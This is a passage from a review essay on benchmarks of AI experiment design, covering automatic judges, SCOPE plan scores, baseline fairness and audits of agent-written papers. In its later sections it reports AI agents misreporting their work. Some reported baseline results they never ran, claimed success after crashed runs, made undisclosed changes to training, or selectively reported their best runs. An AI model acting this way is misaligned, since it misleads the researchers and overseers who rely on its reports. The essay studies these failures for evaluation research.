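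Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best instance-level correlation with the experts on overall quality, at 0.31, which means its scores account for only about a tenth of the variation in theirs. GPT-4.1-mini, the benchmark's own judge, reached 0.19. System-level agreement was much better, at 0.88 for QwQ-32B and 0.71 for GPT-4.1-mini, although the two levels use different coefficients and so are not directly comparable. The system-level coefficient is Kendall's, which is the share of model pairs that the judge and the experts put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.88 means they agreed on the order of about 94% of the pairs.

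A judge can rank models well even if it scores individual designs poorly, because averaging over many designs reduces random error. Suppose one model's designs deserve 4.0 on average and another's 3.5, and the judge's score for a single design is typically off by a point in either direction. The better model would score higher only about 64% of the time if the judge compared one design from each model, but almost always if it compared averages over 100 designs from each.

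Zhao and colleagues conclude that automatic judges are unreliable for this task. That seems right for judging single designs but too harsh for ranking models, at least with the best judges. For an agent choosing which of several ablations to run, though, the instance-level figure is the relevant one. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that all go in the same direction, which may be why GPT-4.1-mini ranked the models fairly well but still placed the best of them level with the experts.

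Disagreement among the experts limits how closely any judge can match their ratings, but the experts agreed too closely for this to be the main reason the judges fall short. Expert disagreement matters more for whole research proposals, where the two experts' ratings in *IdeaScientist* (2026) had a correlation of only 0.56.

Training a judge on expert ratings may help. Bao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on their scientists' ratings. It picked the more novel of two biology hypotheses 69% of the time, while ready-made judges performed at about chance. AbGen-Eval could supply similar training data for ablations, although it has far fewer ratings.

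### Why matching is easier than rating

A judge that matches ablations, as in AblationBench, only has to decide from two descriptions whether they concern the same component and the same change. Rating an ablation's quality requires the judge to check the design against the whole paper, identify missing steps, estimate how informative the result would be, and apply a consistent standard for what separates a 3 from a 4. The judge can give a fluent design a 4 if it misses that the design contradicts the paper.

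Results from other tasks also suggest that narrow comparisons are easier for automatic judges. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on numerical questions about solar-cell materials. With the answer key, Claude Opus 5.5 graded 99.4% of answers correctly, and the much smaller Qwen3-14B graded 88.4% correctly. Without the key, Qwen3-14B accepted 46% of the wrong answers and did little better than chance. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tests agents on open research problems, an automatic grader agreed with experts on all 41 verdicts about whether a submission had followed the requested direction. They agreed less often as the questions became more about scientific merit.

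GPT-4.1-mini gave almost every design a high score, even though it was given the published ablation. It had to rate quality, and a design can differ from the published one and be just as good. A reference design therefore helps a judge less than an answer key does on questions with a single correct answer.

Test builders can make rating more like matching by tying the scale to the reference. In *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 score full experiment plans on a scale where a 4 means that the planned ablations match the paper's and a 5 means that they are better. Across 60 plans, the judge's ablation scores agreed with one expert's at a weighted kappa of 0.80 (weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones). But Liu and colleagues kept revising the rubric and prompt until agreement reached their target, so agreement would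 probably be lower on new plans. A scale like this may also penalise good plans that differ from the published one, as matching does.

### Newer judges still miss what experts see

The judges in AbGen-Eval are models from 2025 or earlier. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) tested two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, as judges of experiment design in chemistry. Ten AI agents had to work out which of 20 candidate mechanisms drove a simulated reaction, and chose the starting concentrations for up to five experiments. The judges read the agents' reasoning and, without a reference design, scored from 0 to 2 how directly each proposed experiment tested the difference the agent had identified between mechanisms.

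Two researchers with chemistry expertise scored 60 of the same proposals. On single proposals, the judges' average score correlated with the two experts' scores at 0.41 and 0.54, while the experts correlated with each other at 0.73. The judges' correlations are higher than the 0.31 in AbGen-Eval, but this is weak evidence that judges have improved, because they pool proposals for different reactions and use a simpler scale. When scores were averaged by agent, the judges' correlations with the experts rose to 0.58 and 0.82. There were only ten agents, and the 95% interval for the 0.58 runs from −0.12 to 0.88.

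The judges were reliable about the best proposals. When both gave the top score, the experts' average was 1.95 out of 2. But no proposal in that comparison got a 0 from both judges, so we can't tell from it whether they recognise a very bad experiment. On a larger sample, the two judges ranked the agents almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98, which shows they are consistent with each other, though they may miss the same flaws.

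Because the reactions were simulated, Kuroki and colleagues could also check the ratings against results. Agents with higher design scores identified the right mechanism more often (a correlation of 0.92 across the ten agents), which suggests that the scores capture something about design skill. However, when Kuroki and colleagues told nine of the agents to reason through four explicit steps, the judges gave all nine higher scores for predicting how each mechanism would respond, but the agents' accuracy did not clearly improve. The changes in accuracy ranged from −5.5 to +4.5 percentage points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

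## Can models plan a full set of experiments, with datasets, baselines and metrics?

A team planning an experiment has to choose the main comparison, test data, baselines and metrics, as well as any ablations. SCOPE, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues published in August 2026, scores all of these choices together.

### How SCOPE scores a plan

Liu and colleagues started with more than 5,200 papers from three leading machine learning conferences and kept the 300 whose code was most popular on GitHub. They give the tested model a paper's research questions, related work, method and any constraints, such as limited memory. The model then plans three types of experiment (the main experiment, ablations, and extra analyses such as testing how sensitive the method is to its settings) and three types of resource (datasets, baselines and metrics). GPT-5.2 compares each of these six parts with the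 published design and scores it from 0 to 5, for a maximum of 30.

A part scores zero if it includes a made-up dataset or baseline, uses a metric that doesn't suit the task, or breaks a stated constraint, however good the rest of it is.

When the judge scores the types of experiment, it must treat the names of datasets and baselines as placeholders. If a plan tests the distraction filter on a different set of questions from the paper's, the judge doesn't mark down the main experiment and counts the difference only when it scores datasets.

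Scores for datasets and baselines depend mostly on the key ones, meaning those the paper uses in its main experiment and in at least two ablations or analyses. Suppose the filter paper compares its filter with two existing rerankers throughout. A plan can still get 3 for baselines if it replaces the less important reranker with an equally good method, but it gets 1 if it replaces both, even with sensible substitutes.

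### A plan that scored 9 out of 30

One of the 300 papers presents SongBloom, which turns lyrics and ten seconds of sample music into a full song. It alternates between sketching a short stretch of the song and generating its audio. The table compares the paper's experiments with a plan by Qwen3-Max, which could search the web.

| Part | Published design | Qwen3-Max's plan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
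| Main experiment | Train the model in two sizes, then compare its songs with other systems' | Take the model as already trained and compare its songs | 1 |
| Ablations | Vary the inputs to the audio stage, the patch length, the number of generation steps and the type of sketch | Remove the audio context, replace the link between the two stages, vary the guidance strength | 2 |
| Analyses | Compare running time with a two-stage design; test model size and fine-tuning | Vary the patch length, the number of generation steps and the length of the sample music | 3 |
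| Datasets | About 100,000 hours of proprietary songs | 200 royalty-free songs, for testing only | 1 |
| Baselines | Eight song generators | MusicGen-Melody, a two-stage pipeline and a variant of SongBloom | 1 |
| Metrics | Share of sung sounds that are wrong, plus measures of style, structure and quality | Timing error of the sung sounds, plus fewer other measures | 1 |

Some of these low scores reflect flaws in the plan that don't depend on what the authors did. One ablation requires retraining the model, but the plan doesn't specify any training data. The main metric comes from a tool that takes the lyrics as given and finds when each sound occurs, so a singer who sang the wrong words at the right times might still score well.

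The baseline score is less fair. The instructions forbid baselines that first appeared in 2025 or later, but at least four of the paper's eight (Suno v4.5, ACE-Step, YuE and DiffRhythm) came out in 2025. A model that followed the instructions could therefore have matched at most four. MusicGen-Melody was still a weak choice, because it works from a description and a melody, not from lyrics.

At the other extreme, GPT-5.2 scored 24 for a paper on SE-Agent, a method that improves coding agents by revising and combining their earlier attempts. It got 4 for each type of experiment, 3 for datasets, 4 for baselines and 5 for metrics. SCOPE is supposed to withhold the paper's choices, but the printed overview of the model's input names the dataset, the metrics and both baselines. If the model saw that text, its full marks for metrics aren't evidence that it can choose metrics itself.

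### Scores, search and a staged workflow

The average score was 14.81, or about 2.5 per part. The table shows the results for the seven main models, all from 2025. The first two score columns are sums of the averages for plans written without search.

| Model | Types of experiment (of 15) | Resources (of 15) | Total | Total with search | Total with staged workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 11.80 | 6.82 | 18.62 | 18.38 | 19.68 |
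| GPT-5.2 | 11.43 | 6.78 | 18.22 | 16.77 | 20.47 |
| Kimi-K2 | 9.93 | 5.69 | 15.62 | 15.60 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.21 | 5.71 | 13.92 | 13.76 | 17.98 |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.80 | 5.25 | 13.05 | 12.88 | 14.86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.18 | 5.48 | 12.65 | 12.66 | 14.42 |
| Grok-4 | 7.30 | 5.25 | 12.55 | 13.12 | 16.79 |

Every model did better on types of experiment than on resources. Average scores for baselines ranged from about 1.6 to 2.3 out of 5, and no model averaged 3 or more on any of the three resource parts. The models differed much less on resources than on types of experiment. Claude 4.5 Sonnet beat Gemini 3 Pro by 4.6 points on types of experiment but by only 1.3 on resources.

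Web search made no statistically significant difference to the total for five of the seven models. With search, GPT-5.2 gained 0.14 to 0.21 points on each resource part but lost 0.48 to 0.82 on each type of experiment. Liu and colleagues suggest that unfiltered search results disrupted its planning. Search also raised the share of DeepSeek-V3.2's plans with a zeroed part from 7.67% to 14%, although this share fell for four of the other models.

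The staged workflow, OptED, separates these tasks. The model first searches for datasets and baselines and records a reason for each choice, then designs the experiments around them, and finally assembles the plan. It works in small steps, with up to 70 rounds for the first stage and 50 for the second, and has a checklist for each of these stages. OptED scored 2.8 points higher on average than ordinary search. The gain over plans written without search was smaller for the two strongest models, at 1.1 points for Claude and 2.3 for GPT-5.2.

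Liu and colleagues ran an ablation of OptED on three models. For DeepSeek-V3.2, splitting the work into stages added 1.2 points over ordinary search, working in small steps added 2.3 more, and the written guidance added 0.7. But working in small steps also gives the model many more chances to search and revise. The paper doesn't include a control with as many rounds of revision but without the structure, which would show whether the structure matters.

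### Is choosing resources the real weakness?

Liu and colleagues conclude that choosing resources is the main bottleneck. Every model scored lower on resources than on types of experiment, and the gap persists under OptED, where GPT-5.2 scored 8.04 for resources and 12.43 for types of experiment. But a plan can do well on types of experiment by proposing the right kind of test, while doing well on resources mostly requires naming the same ones as the paper. A 2 for baselines therefore can't be compared directly with a 4 for ablations.

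SCOPE does not compare the models with experts who planned the same experiments under the same rules. If experts also scored about 2 for baselines, the gap would come from the rubric rather than the models.

The rubric partly answers the objection that a different baseline may be just as good. The judge must accept different names for the same resource and give credit for sensible substitutes, and can award a 5 to a plan that improves on the paper's comparisons. But a 5 for baselines also requires that no key baseline is missing, so a plan that substitutes another baseline for a key one may still not get a 5.

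A human expert also scored 60 of the plans. The expert and the GPT-5.2 judge agreed least on baselines (weighted kappa 0.73) and datasets (0.74). The judge tended to score both slightly lower than the expert did, which would account for a little of the gap.

The check provides less support for high scores. Liu and colleagues report that the expert and the judge both rarely gave 5s in the sample, yet Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 4.62 for its analyses across the benchmark. With whole-number scores, that average requires a 5 on at least 62% of papers, so GPT-5.2 usually rated Claude's analyses as better than the published ones. The sample can't have contained many plans like these, so the expert's scores do little to confirm the highest marks for types of experiment. Those marks explain much of why the gap is so wide for Claude.

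GPT-5.2 also judged the plans, including its own, and Liu and colleagues report no results from a second judge. A bias towards its own plans could have affected the ranking, especially under OptED, where it came first. But it ranked Claude above itself on the single-pass plans, and such a bias wouldn't explain why all the other models also did worse on resources.

The choice of papers is also a limitation. Liu and colleagues ranked them by how many people had bookmarked or copied their code, as a sign of recognition and reproducibility. But useful code can come with poorly chosen baselines, so a plan with better ones may lose points. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the results are most reliable for mainstream topics such as generative models. Models are also most likely to have seen popular papers in training, but that would tend to raise the resource scores.

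*AgentExpt* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence that authors' choices of baselines and datasets are hard to predict. It collected the baselines and datasets used in 108,825 papers from ten AI conferences and trained a system to recommend them from a summary of a paper's abstract. On later papers, the system's top 20 suggestions included 45% of the baselines and 30% of the datasets that those papers used. Papers in the collection use about five baselines and three datasets on average, so 20 suggestions left a lot of room for wrong guesses.

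These figures don't show how good the other suggestions were. Li and colleagues also found that the system relied heavily on other papers' descriptions of how they used a baseline. It found 37% of the baselines without those descriptions, and 42% without each baseline's own description. Researchers' choices of baselines seem to follow the conventions of their field as well as the needs of the experiment, so matching those choices partly tests how well a model reproduces the conventions. This is useful, because results are easier to compare when everyone uses the same baselines, but it doesn't show whether the model can identify the comparison that would best test a claim.

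SCOPE shows that these models often failed to name the resources that authors used, but it is much weaker evidence that the resources they named instead were worse.

### Two earlier tests of whole plans

For *AAAR-1.0* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2024), ten senior PhD students listed the key experiments in 100 papers, an average of 5.7 per paper. GPT-4 removed sentences that gave the experiments away from the text that preceded them. A model then read that text and wrote its own list of experiments. GPT-4o checked each list against the other, and experts assessed the model's proposals that hadn't matched.

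The best models, o3-mini and o1-preview, had an F1 of about 0.30. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest recall, at 0.42, but only 24% of its proposals matched.

For 15 of the papers, three experts judged that 22% of Claude's unmatched proposals, 31% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's and 36% of o1-preview's were necessary to support the paper's main claim. If the 36% figure held for all 100 papers, counting necessary proposals as correct would raise o1-preview's precision from 28% to about 54%. This correction is much larger than the one for AblationBench, which was seven percentage points.

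But the experts were probably too generous. Their instructions defined a necessary experiment as one whose absence would very likely get the paper rejected, yet all of these papers had appeared at well-known conferences. Some of the "new" experiments may also have been in the papers already. In one example from Lou and colleagues, the model proposed testing existing models, without further training, on WiCE, a dataset for checking claims in Wikipedia. The experts rated this test as necessary, but the published list already includes it, so the judge should have counted the proposal as a match. The low precision came partly from such mistakes and partly from gaps in the reference.

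*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can carry out a whole experiment, using 461 tasks from 51 papers. For each task, the agent gets a research question, an outline of the method and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed. o3-mini grades the agent's design against criteria such as the right variables, constants and procedure, and the design score is the share of criteria met.

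Average design scores ranged from 0.1% to 20.6%. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored highest, using OpenHands, a system that lets a model write and run code. In a different agent system, the same model scored 6.4%, and Amazon Nova Pro scored 0.1%, down from 18.2% in OpenHands. A model's knowledge of experiment design doesn't change with the software around it, so the score must also depend on how the agent spends its time and whether it writes its design down. Tasks had a 40-minute limit, and agents in the second system often used all of it.

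Kon and colleagues also sorted the agents' errors. The most common design error, at 16%, was leaving out variables or misclassifying them, for example by varying something that should stay fixed. Another 8% were additions not in the reference, such as an extra image model or extra settings to vary. Some of these may have been harmless or even useful.

*EXP-Bench* can also be used without the coding. *PersonaScienceBench* (2026) has agents write only the design, including controls and an analysis plan, and scores each design by how much of the reference it covers. Failed runs therefore don't affect the score, but a good score doesn't show that the experiment would work.

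### Choosing datasets and metrics without an answer key

A test can avoid published designs if its builders create the options themselves. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) did this in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* to test two systems that automate research from idea to paper, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task in which a program learns a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes, and made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty. They gave each dataset a meaningless five-letter name and changed the order of the datasets between runs. The systems had to pick four on which to test a new method. In one condition they also saw the best previous score on each dataset, which was lower for harder datasets.

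Agent Laboratory chose the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it saw the scores and chose any datasets, and in 79.6% of 927 runs without the scores. Without the scores, this did no harm, because the order was random and nothing distinguished the datasets. With the scores, the system could have chosen datasets of varying difficulty, but it almost always ignored the scores.

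The AI Scientist v2 did use the previous scores, but they led it to choose easier datasets. When it saw the scores, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% when it didn't, which is close to the 20% expected by chance. Easy datasets leave little room for a new method to improve on old ones, so tests on them are less informative. Because the two conditions differ only in whether the system saw the scores, this is clearer evidence of poor dataset choice than a low matching score. However, the comparison covers two systems built on older models, and only about a third of The AI Scientist v2's plans named any datasets.

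Luo and colleagues tested how two AI systems choose metrics. They defined two equally valid metrics, one giving more weight to sequences with many shapes and the other to sequences with many colours. They then added errors to the test labels that lowered one metric more than the other, so a system could make its results look better by reporting only the higher one. They found no evidence that either system did this deliberately, but the choice of metric was arbitrary. It could depend on which metric the instructions mentioned first, and sometimes a system replaced the requested metrics with its own.

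Both systems also sometimes used part of a dataset, or made up a new one, without saying so in the finished paper. Such choices are hard to detect afterwards. When Luo and colleagues had a language model check for these and other flaws, it was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code.

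## Do AI research agents compare against strong, fairly treated baselines?

SCOPE rewards plans that name the same baselines as the published paper. Such a plan can still make an unfair comparison, because published papers use weak baselines too. Judging fairness requires a standard that doesn't depend on the paper's choices.

A fair comparison includes the strongest existing method for the problem and the closest one, meaning the one that differs least from the new method. These may be the same method. Each baseline gets as much tuning as the new method, the same data and compute, and the same evaluation.

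A comparison can fail because the team never chose the right baseline or because it ran the baseline badly. In the invented figures for the distraction filter, the old system scored 60% with default settings and 64% with careful tuning, and the new system scored 70%. Suppose another group has published a rival filter that would reach 67% with the same tuning, but the team never tries it. The team reports a gain of ten points over the untuned old system, when a fair comparison would show a gain of three. Of the seven extra points, four come from not tuning the old system and three from leaving out the rival filter.

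A well-read reviewer can spot a missing baseline from the paper alone, but usually needs the code and logs to find out how much tuning each method got.

### How much unequal tuning adds

Suppose two methods are equally good, and their scores across settings follow the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 20 settings will score, on average, about 1.87 points higher than a single setting. A team that reports the best of 20 settings for its own method but only one setting for the baseline should therefore expect to lead by that much, even though its method is no better. Its method will also score higher than the baseline 20 times out of 21, because each of the 21 settings is equally likely to score highest and 20 of them belong to the team's method.

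In general,

expected lead = σ × (m(k) − m(j)),

where σ is the standard deviation across settings, k and j are the numbers of settings tried for the new method and the baseline, and m(n) is the expected highest value among n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table gives the lead when the team tries 20 settings for its own method and σ is one point.

| Settings tried for the baseline | Expected lead of the new method |
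|---|---|
| 1 | 1.87 points |
| 5 | 0.70 points |
| 10 | 0.33 points |
| 20 | 0 |
| 80 | −0.56 points |

Even a little tuning helps a lot. Trying five settings for the baseline removes over 60% of the false lead.

The last row shows that an equal number of settings and equal compute can conflict as tests of fairness. If the new method takes four times as long to train, trying 20 settings for each method gives the new one four times as much compute. With equal compute, the baseline would get 80 settings and would be expected to win by about half a point. Neither rule is obviously right, so a good paper states which one it used.

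This calculation simplifies real cases. Similar settings give similar scores, so trying 20 of them may be equivalent to trying fewer independent ones. A baseline's default settings also aren't chosen at random. If its developers tuned them on the same dataset, they are probably much better than average, but they may be worse on a new dataset.

Some of the variation between settings is also luck, from the seed or the choice of test questions. If luck accounts for half of the variance, the winning setting would keep only half of its 1.87-point lead in a rerun with a new seed and new questions. Choosing the settings on separate validation data keeps the part due to luck out of the reported score, but only tuning the baseline equally would remove the rest of the lead.

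### Human researchers have made the same mistakes

In language modelling, for example, Melis and colleagues found that an old network design beat newer ones once all of them were tuned equally. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) found a similar problem in recommender systems, which suggest products or films. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, they examined 18 neural-network methods from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, often beat six of the seven. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

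They blamed both kinds of error. Researchers had often compared neural methods only with other neural methods, and had not tuned the baselines properly. Once a weak method had appeared at a good conference, later papers used it as a baseline. AI agents learn from this literature, so some of their habits may come from it. Since published papers have the same problem, an agent's weak baselines don't by themselves show that it is worse than a typical researcher.

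### Strong baselines that agents left out

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 117 papers that AI agents had produced from idea to manuscript. Codex (running on GPT-5.4), Claude Code (Opus 4.6) and Kimi Code (K2.5) each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics. Two of the human auditors reviewed every paper together, including its code and results.

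All three agents tended to compare their methods with older baselines, even when their related-work sections mentioned newer, stronger ones. This went against their instructions, which asked for at least one strong or recent baseline, required equal compute and tuning for all methods, and ruled out intentionally weak comparisons. The agents may have chosen older methods partly because these are often easier to run. Limited hardware probably wasn't a reason, because Codex's papers scored no better when it repeated eight of the topics on eight faster processors instead of one.

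Claude Code wrote a paper on how the steps of a data-cleaning pipeline affect one another, but it seems to have missed the most relevant earlier work. According to Zhang and colleagues, the paper closely resembles an earlier study called ShapleyPipe but doesn't cite it or compare against it. Without that comparison, the paper can't show that its approach is new or better.

The three AI agents that reviewed every paper don't seem to have penalised this much. They had access to each paper's code and logs and were instructed to run at least five searches for earlier work. They gave the data-cleaning paper an average of 5.33 out of 10, compared with about 4.6 for Claude Code's papers overall, so they either missed ShapleyPipe or didn't consider its absence serious.

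The audit is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many papers had outdated baselines, and they didn't audit human-written papers in the same way. Because the two auditors worked together, there is also no measure of how often they would have agreed independently.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on only two projects, each based on the central question of an unpublished paper. The agent had six days and $3,000 of model usage per project. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers, and so knew the questions unusually well, reviewed the results as if for a conference. They rejected both, with overall scores of 1 and 2 out of 6.

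In one project, the agent had to design a detector that raises an alarm when incoming data has changed in a way that makes TabPFN less accurate. TabPFN is a model that makes predictions from tables of data without further training. The agent's detector beat two published ones, Detectron and D3M, on artificial changes to the data. But the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, thought the agent's detector was either an existing method or a simplified version of another, called the suitability filter. If so, the closest baseline was the suitability filter, and beating Detectron and D3M is little evidence that the agent had added anything.

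The detector also did worse on real changes than on the easier, artificial ones. Its AUROC (the probability that it ranks a harmful change above a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.76 to 0.60. The agent reported results for Detectron and D3M only on the artificial data, so the detector's lead over them may not carry over to real changes.

Nguyen had worked on the same problem with a different approach and knew that an AI had written the paper, so he may have been harsher than a neutral reviewer. But his objection about the suitability filter is specific enough for other experts to check.

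### Baselines that agents ran badly or not at all

D3M was a sensible method to compare with, but the agent wrote its own version even though the original code is public. Nguyen asked why, and requested a comparison between the two versions. A mistake in a rewritten baseline will usually lower its score and make the new method look better. An agent also has less reason to look for bugs in a losing baseline than in its own method when that is losing.

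The agent had raised the same problem in its final review of its own paper, where it wrote that beating its own reimplementations was "weaker than beating released code". It submitted the paper anyway, with 59% of its model budget unspent. So this failure wasn't simply due to ignorance or a lack of money, although only two hours remained before the deadline.

Other agents planned baselines but never ran them. Zhang and colleagues found that in 28 of the 117 papers (24%), the experiments didn't match the plan or the manuscript, for example because the code left out a planned baseline or ablation. The mismatch rate was 33% for Kimi Code, 21% for Codex and 18% for Claude Code. The count doesn't separate missing baselines from missing ablations.

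Zhang and colleagues attributed Kimi Code's high rate to overambitious plans, which averaged 13 experiments per paper. But Claude Code planned almost 11 and had the lowest rate, while Codex planned fewer than six. Claude Code also spent an average of 13 hours on each paper, compared with about four for Kimi Code, so the time an agent spends may matter as much as the number of experiments it plans.

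Kimi Code also reported results for baselines that it had never run, which is worse than leaving them out. In 77% of its papers, some numbers didn't match the underlying files, or the text described methods or settings that the code didn't use. The same was true of 31% of Claude Code's papers and 5% of Codex's. But Codex's papers were often narrow, and the auditors judged 41% of them underpowered, for example because they used a single small dataset or a single seed. The agents' instructions may have contributed to the use of single seeds, since they called for "a fixed random seed" while the reviewers' instructions called for several.

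Choosing a baseline is easiest to separate from running it when someone else has made the choice. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an agent reproduce 30 well-known machine learning methods, such as image classifiers and text summarisers. A written specification for each method listed the datasets, baselines and expected results.

In at least three of the 30 runs, the agent still failed to produce the baseline results. For SimCLR, a way of training image models without labels, the agent queued the baselines but never ran them. For DDIM, whose main advantage is generating images faster than the earlier method DDPM, the agent never ran DDPM. For PPO, a method for training agents by trial and error, it had no results for either of the older methods in the comparison. All nine PPO training runs on simulated robots also crashed, but the agent claimed success on that kind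 of task in its report because PPO had worked on a much simpler one.

Automatic checks flagged 17 of the 30 runs, including six in which the agent had changed the training or evaluation without disclosing it. One of the six involved PEGASUS, a summarisation model whose strength comes from extensive pre-training. The agent couldn't download the pre-trained version, so it trained the model from scratch on 50,000 examples. PEGASUS scored 32% below BERT and 55% below BART, although it had beaten both in the original paper.

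In a reproduction, this kind of shortcut makes the published method look bad, and a reader who knows the original result will be suspicious. If PEGASUS were the baseline in an agent's own project, the same shortcut would make it easy for the new method to win, and the final table might not look odd.

These rates may not be typical, and the individual cases are more informative than the total of 17. The specifications asked for small-scale reproductions, and the printed example allows a laptop graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, so some cuts were unavoidable. Yu and colleagues also relied on software and a language model to find problems, and they categorized failures partly by searching for phrases such as "from scratch". Two of the flags concern only the names of files or metrics.

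Such problems are easy to miss when reading only the finished paper. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, an automatic reviewer given only the manuscripts scored Claude Code's papers 5.45 out of 10 on average, about the same as human submissions to ICLR. The three AI reviewers that also had access to the code and logs scored them 0.85 points lower. Because these were different reviewers, access to the code may not explain the whole drop.

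### A fair comparison that overturned a claim

The second project in Kirgis and colleagues' study shows that an agent can treat a baseline fairly, at least when pushed. The agent controlled a language model's personality traits, such as formality or caution, by changing the model's weights. The main competing method is activation steering, which alters the model's internal signals as it runs and leaves the weights unchanged.

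An AI reviewer gave the agent's first draft 3 out of 10 and asked for stronger experiments. The agent then tested a rival steering method with the same training budget, and the result overturned its paper's main claim. David Africa, who reviewed the project for the source paper, noted that changing the weights was no better than steering once the two had the same capacity.

So the agent could design an equal-budget comparison, run it and accept an unwelcome answer, but it lacked the judgment to do so before making the claim. In the TabPFN project, by contrast, it found a weakness in its own comparison and left it in the paper. With one project of each kind, we can't tell which response is more typical of the model.

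Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same general failures, such as experiments too small to support a conclusion. But this agent found and used a real dataset in which the data changed over time or between groups, while the first agent had mostly avoided such datasets. Models stronger than both have since come out.

### Reporting the best of many runs

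An agent can also make a comparison unfair after the experiments finish by choosing which of its own runs to report. This has the same effect as tuning only the new method, because the paper compares the new method's best result from many attempts with a single baseline result.

Luo and colleagues found that Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 both decide which experiments to write up using an internal score that takes test-set results into account. Both systematically favoured runs with strong test results, even when those runs had done poorly on the training or validation data. Neither system trained on the test data, so the test results influenced the paper only through this selection. This bias comes partly from how the developers built the scoring, so it may be weak evidence of what the underlying language models would choose on their own.

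In InnovationEval, a 2026 case study by Owen, general-purpose agents also trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they were aware of it. Without the selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

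The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study behaved better. A review of their logs and code found no hidden or misrepresented experiments, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Seven of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected selective reporting. The task may explain the difference. Agents that submit a score for each dataset gain directly from picking the best run, whereas these agents had to write a paper that would pass review.

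*Inference after coding agents* (2026) offers a more controlled measurement, though from statistics rather than machine learning. It examined agents that estimated an effect on employment and had to decide how to measure employment and whether to adjust for differences between chains of businesses. The agents picked a given option between 2 and 12.6 times as often when it produced the most statistically significant result, but they also favoured options that seemed sensible to them. In one case, Claude declined to lead with its strongest result because "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence".

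Recognising selective reporting is easier than avoiding it. One task in *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a benchmark of research skills, gives the model 12 experiments and a supervisor who wants to publish only the one with a p-value of 0.031. If the experiments were independent and none had a real effect, at least one would still have a p-value that low about 31% of the time. The usual correction divides the 0.05 threshold by 12, giving 0.0042, so the result is no longer significant. But the task's text includes this corrected threshold and labels the omission selective reporting. A model could therefore pass by repeating the instructions, which wouldn't show how it would report its own experiments.

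Even without any selection, a comparison may use the wrong numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numerical claims in 18 of the papers that agents had written for *Into the Unknown*. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. If one of those numbers is a baseline's score, the paper may be comparing two methods on different data or metrics, and so unintentionally fail the test of equal evaluation. A check that only looked for each number somewhere in the files accepted between 87% and 95% of the misattributed numbers.

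### How a benchmark could score fairness

None of the benchmarks described so far scores baseline fairness separately. Zhang and colleagues' audit comes closest, since its reviewers were asked whether all methods had the same data and compute. But their answer goes into a single mark for experimental rigor, which also covers ablations, repeated runs, error bars and significance tests. A paper with thorough ablations and an untuned baseline could get the same mark as one with weak ablations and a well-tuned baseline.

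A direct score could measure how many points of a reported gain come from unfair treatment. The test builder would choose a problem with a pool of existing methods, tune each one carefully and keep the results hidden. The agent would develop a new method and compare it with whatever baselines it liked. Afterwards, the builder would count how many settings the agent had tried for its own method and rerun its strongest baseline with the same number of settings, the same data and compute, and the same evaluation. Two differences would then separate the errors:

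running error = score in the fair rerun − score the agent reported

choice error = score of the best method in the pool − score in the fair rerun

In the filter example, the rerun would raise the old system's score from 60% to 64%, so the running error would be four points. The rival filter's 67% is three points above the rerun, so the choice error would be three points. The choice error would be meaningful only if the builder tuned the methods in the pool on the same budget as the rerun.

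The builder would need complete logs to count the settings, and would have to confirm that each reported number came from the run it was attributed to. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that does part of this. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers it certified, but it could certify only about a quarter of the claims, so people would have to check most of the rest.

A version that needs fewer resources would give the agent a "new" method that is really the baseline under another name, with its code rewritten to make the match less obvious. The correct finding would then be no difference. A single project could show a lead by luck, but an average reported lead of two points over many such projects could only come from how the agents had treated the two methods. This version would measure tuning, evaluation and selective reporting, but not whether the agent can find the strongest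 baseline, because the builder supplies it.

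## Do models choose controls that isolate a cause?

A comparison with a strong, well-tuned baseline can show that a new method works better. To show why, a team also needs controls that rule out other explanations. Some benchmarks test for such controls by grading the agent's conclusion instead of its experimental design. The test builder already knows the answer, and the agent can design any experiment to find it. An agent that overlooks a serious confound will usually reach the wrong answer.

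### Rediscovering published findings

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) takes the answers for its main tasks from 30 papers on the behaviour of language models. The agent gets a paper's research question, the datasets and the metric, but not the experiment design or the conclusion. In one task, the agent investigates how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant passage sits in a long prompt. The published answer is a U-shaped curve, with accuracy highest when the passage comes at the start or the end.

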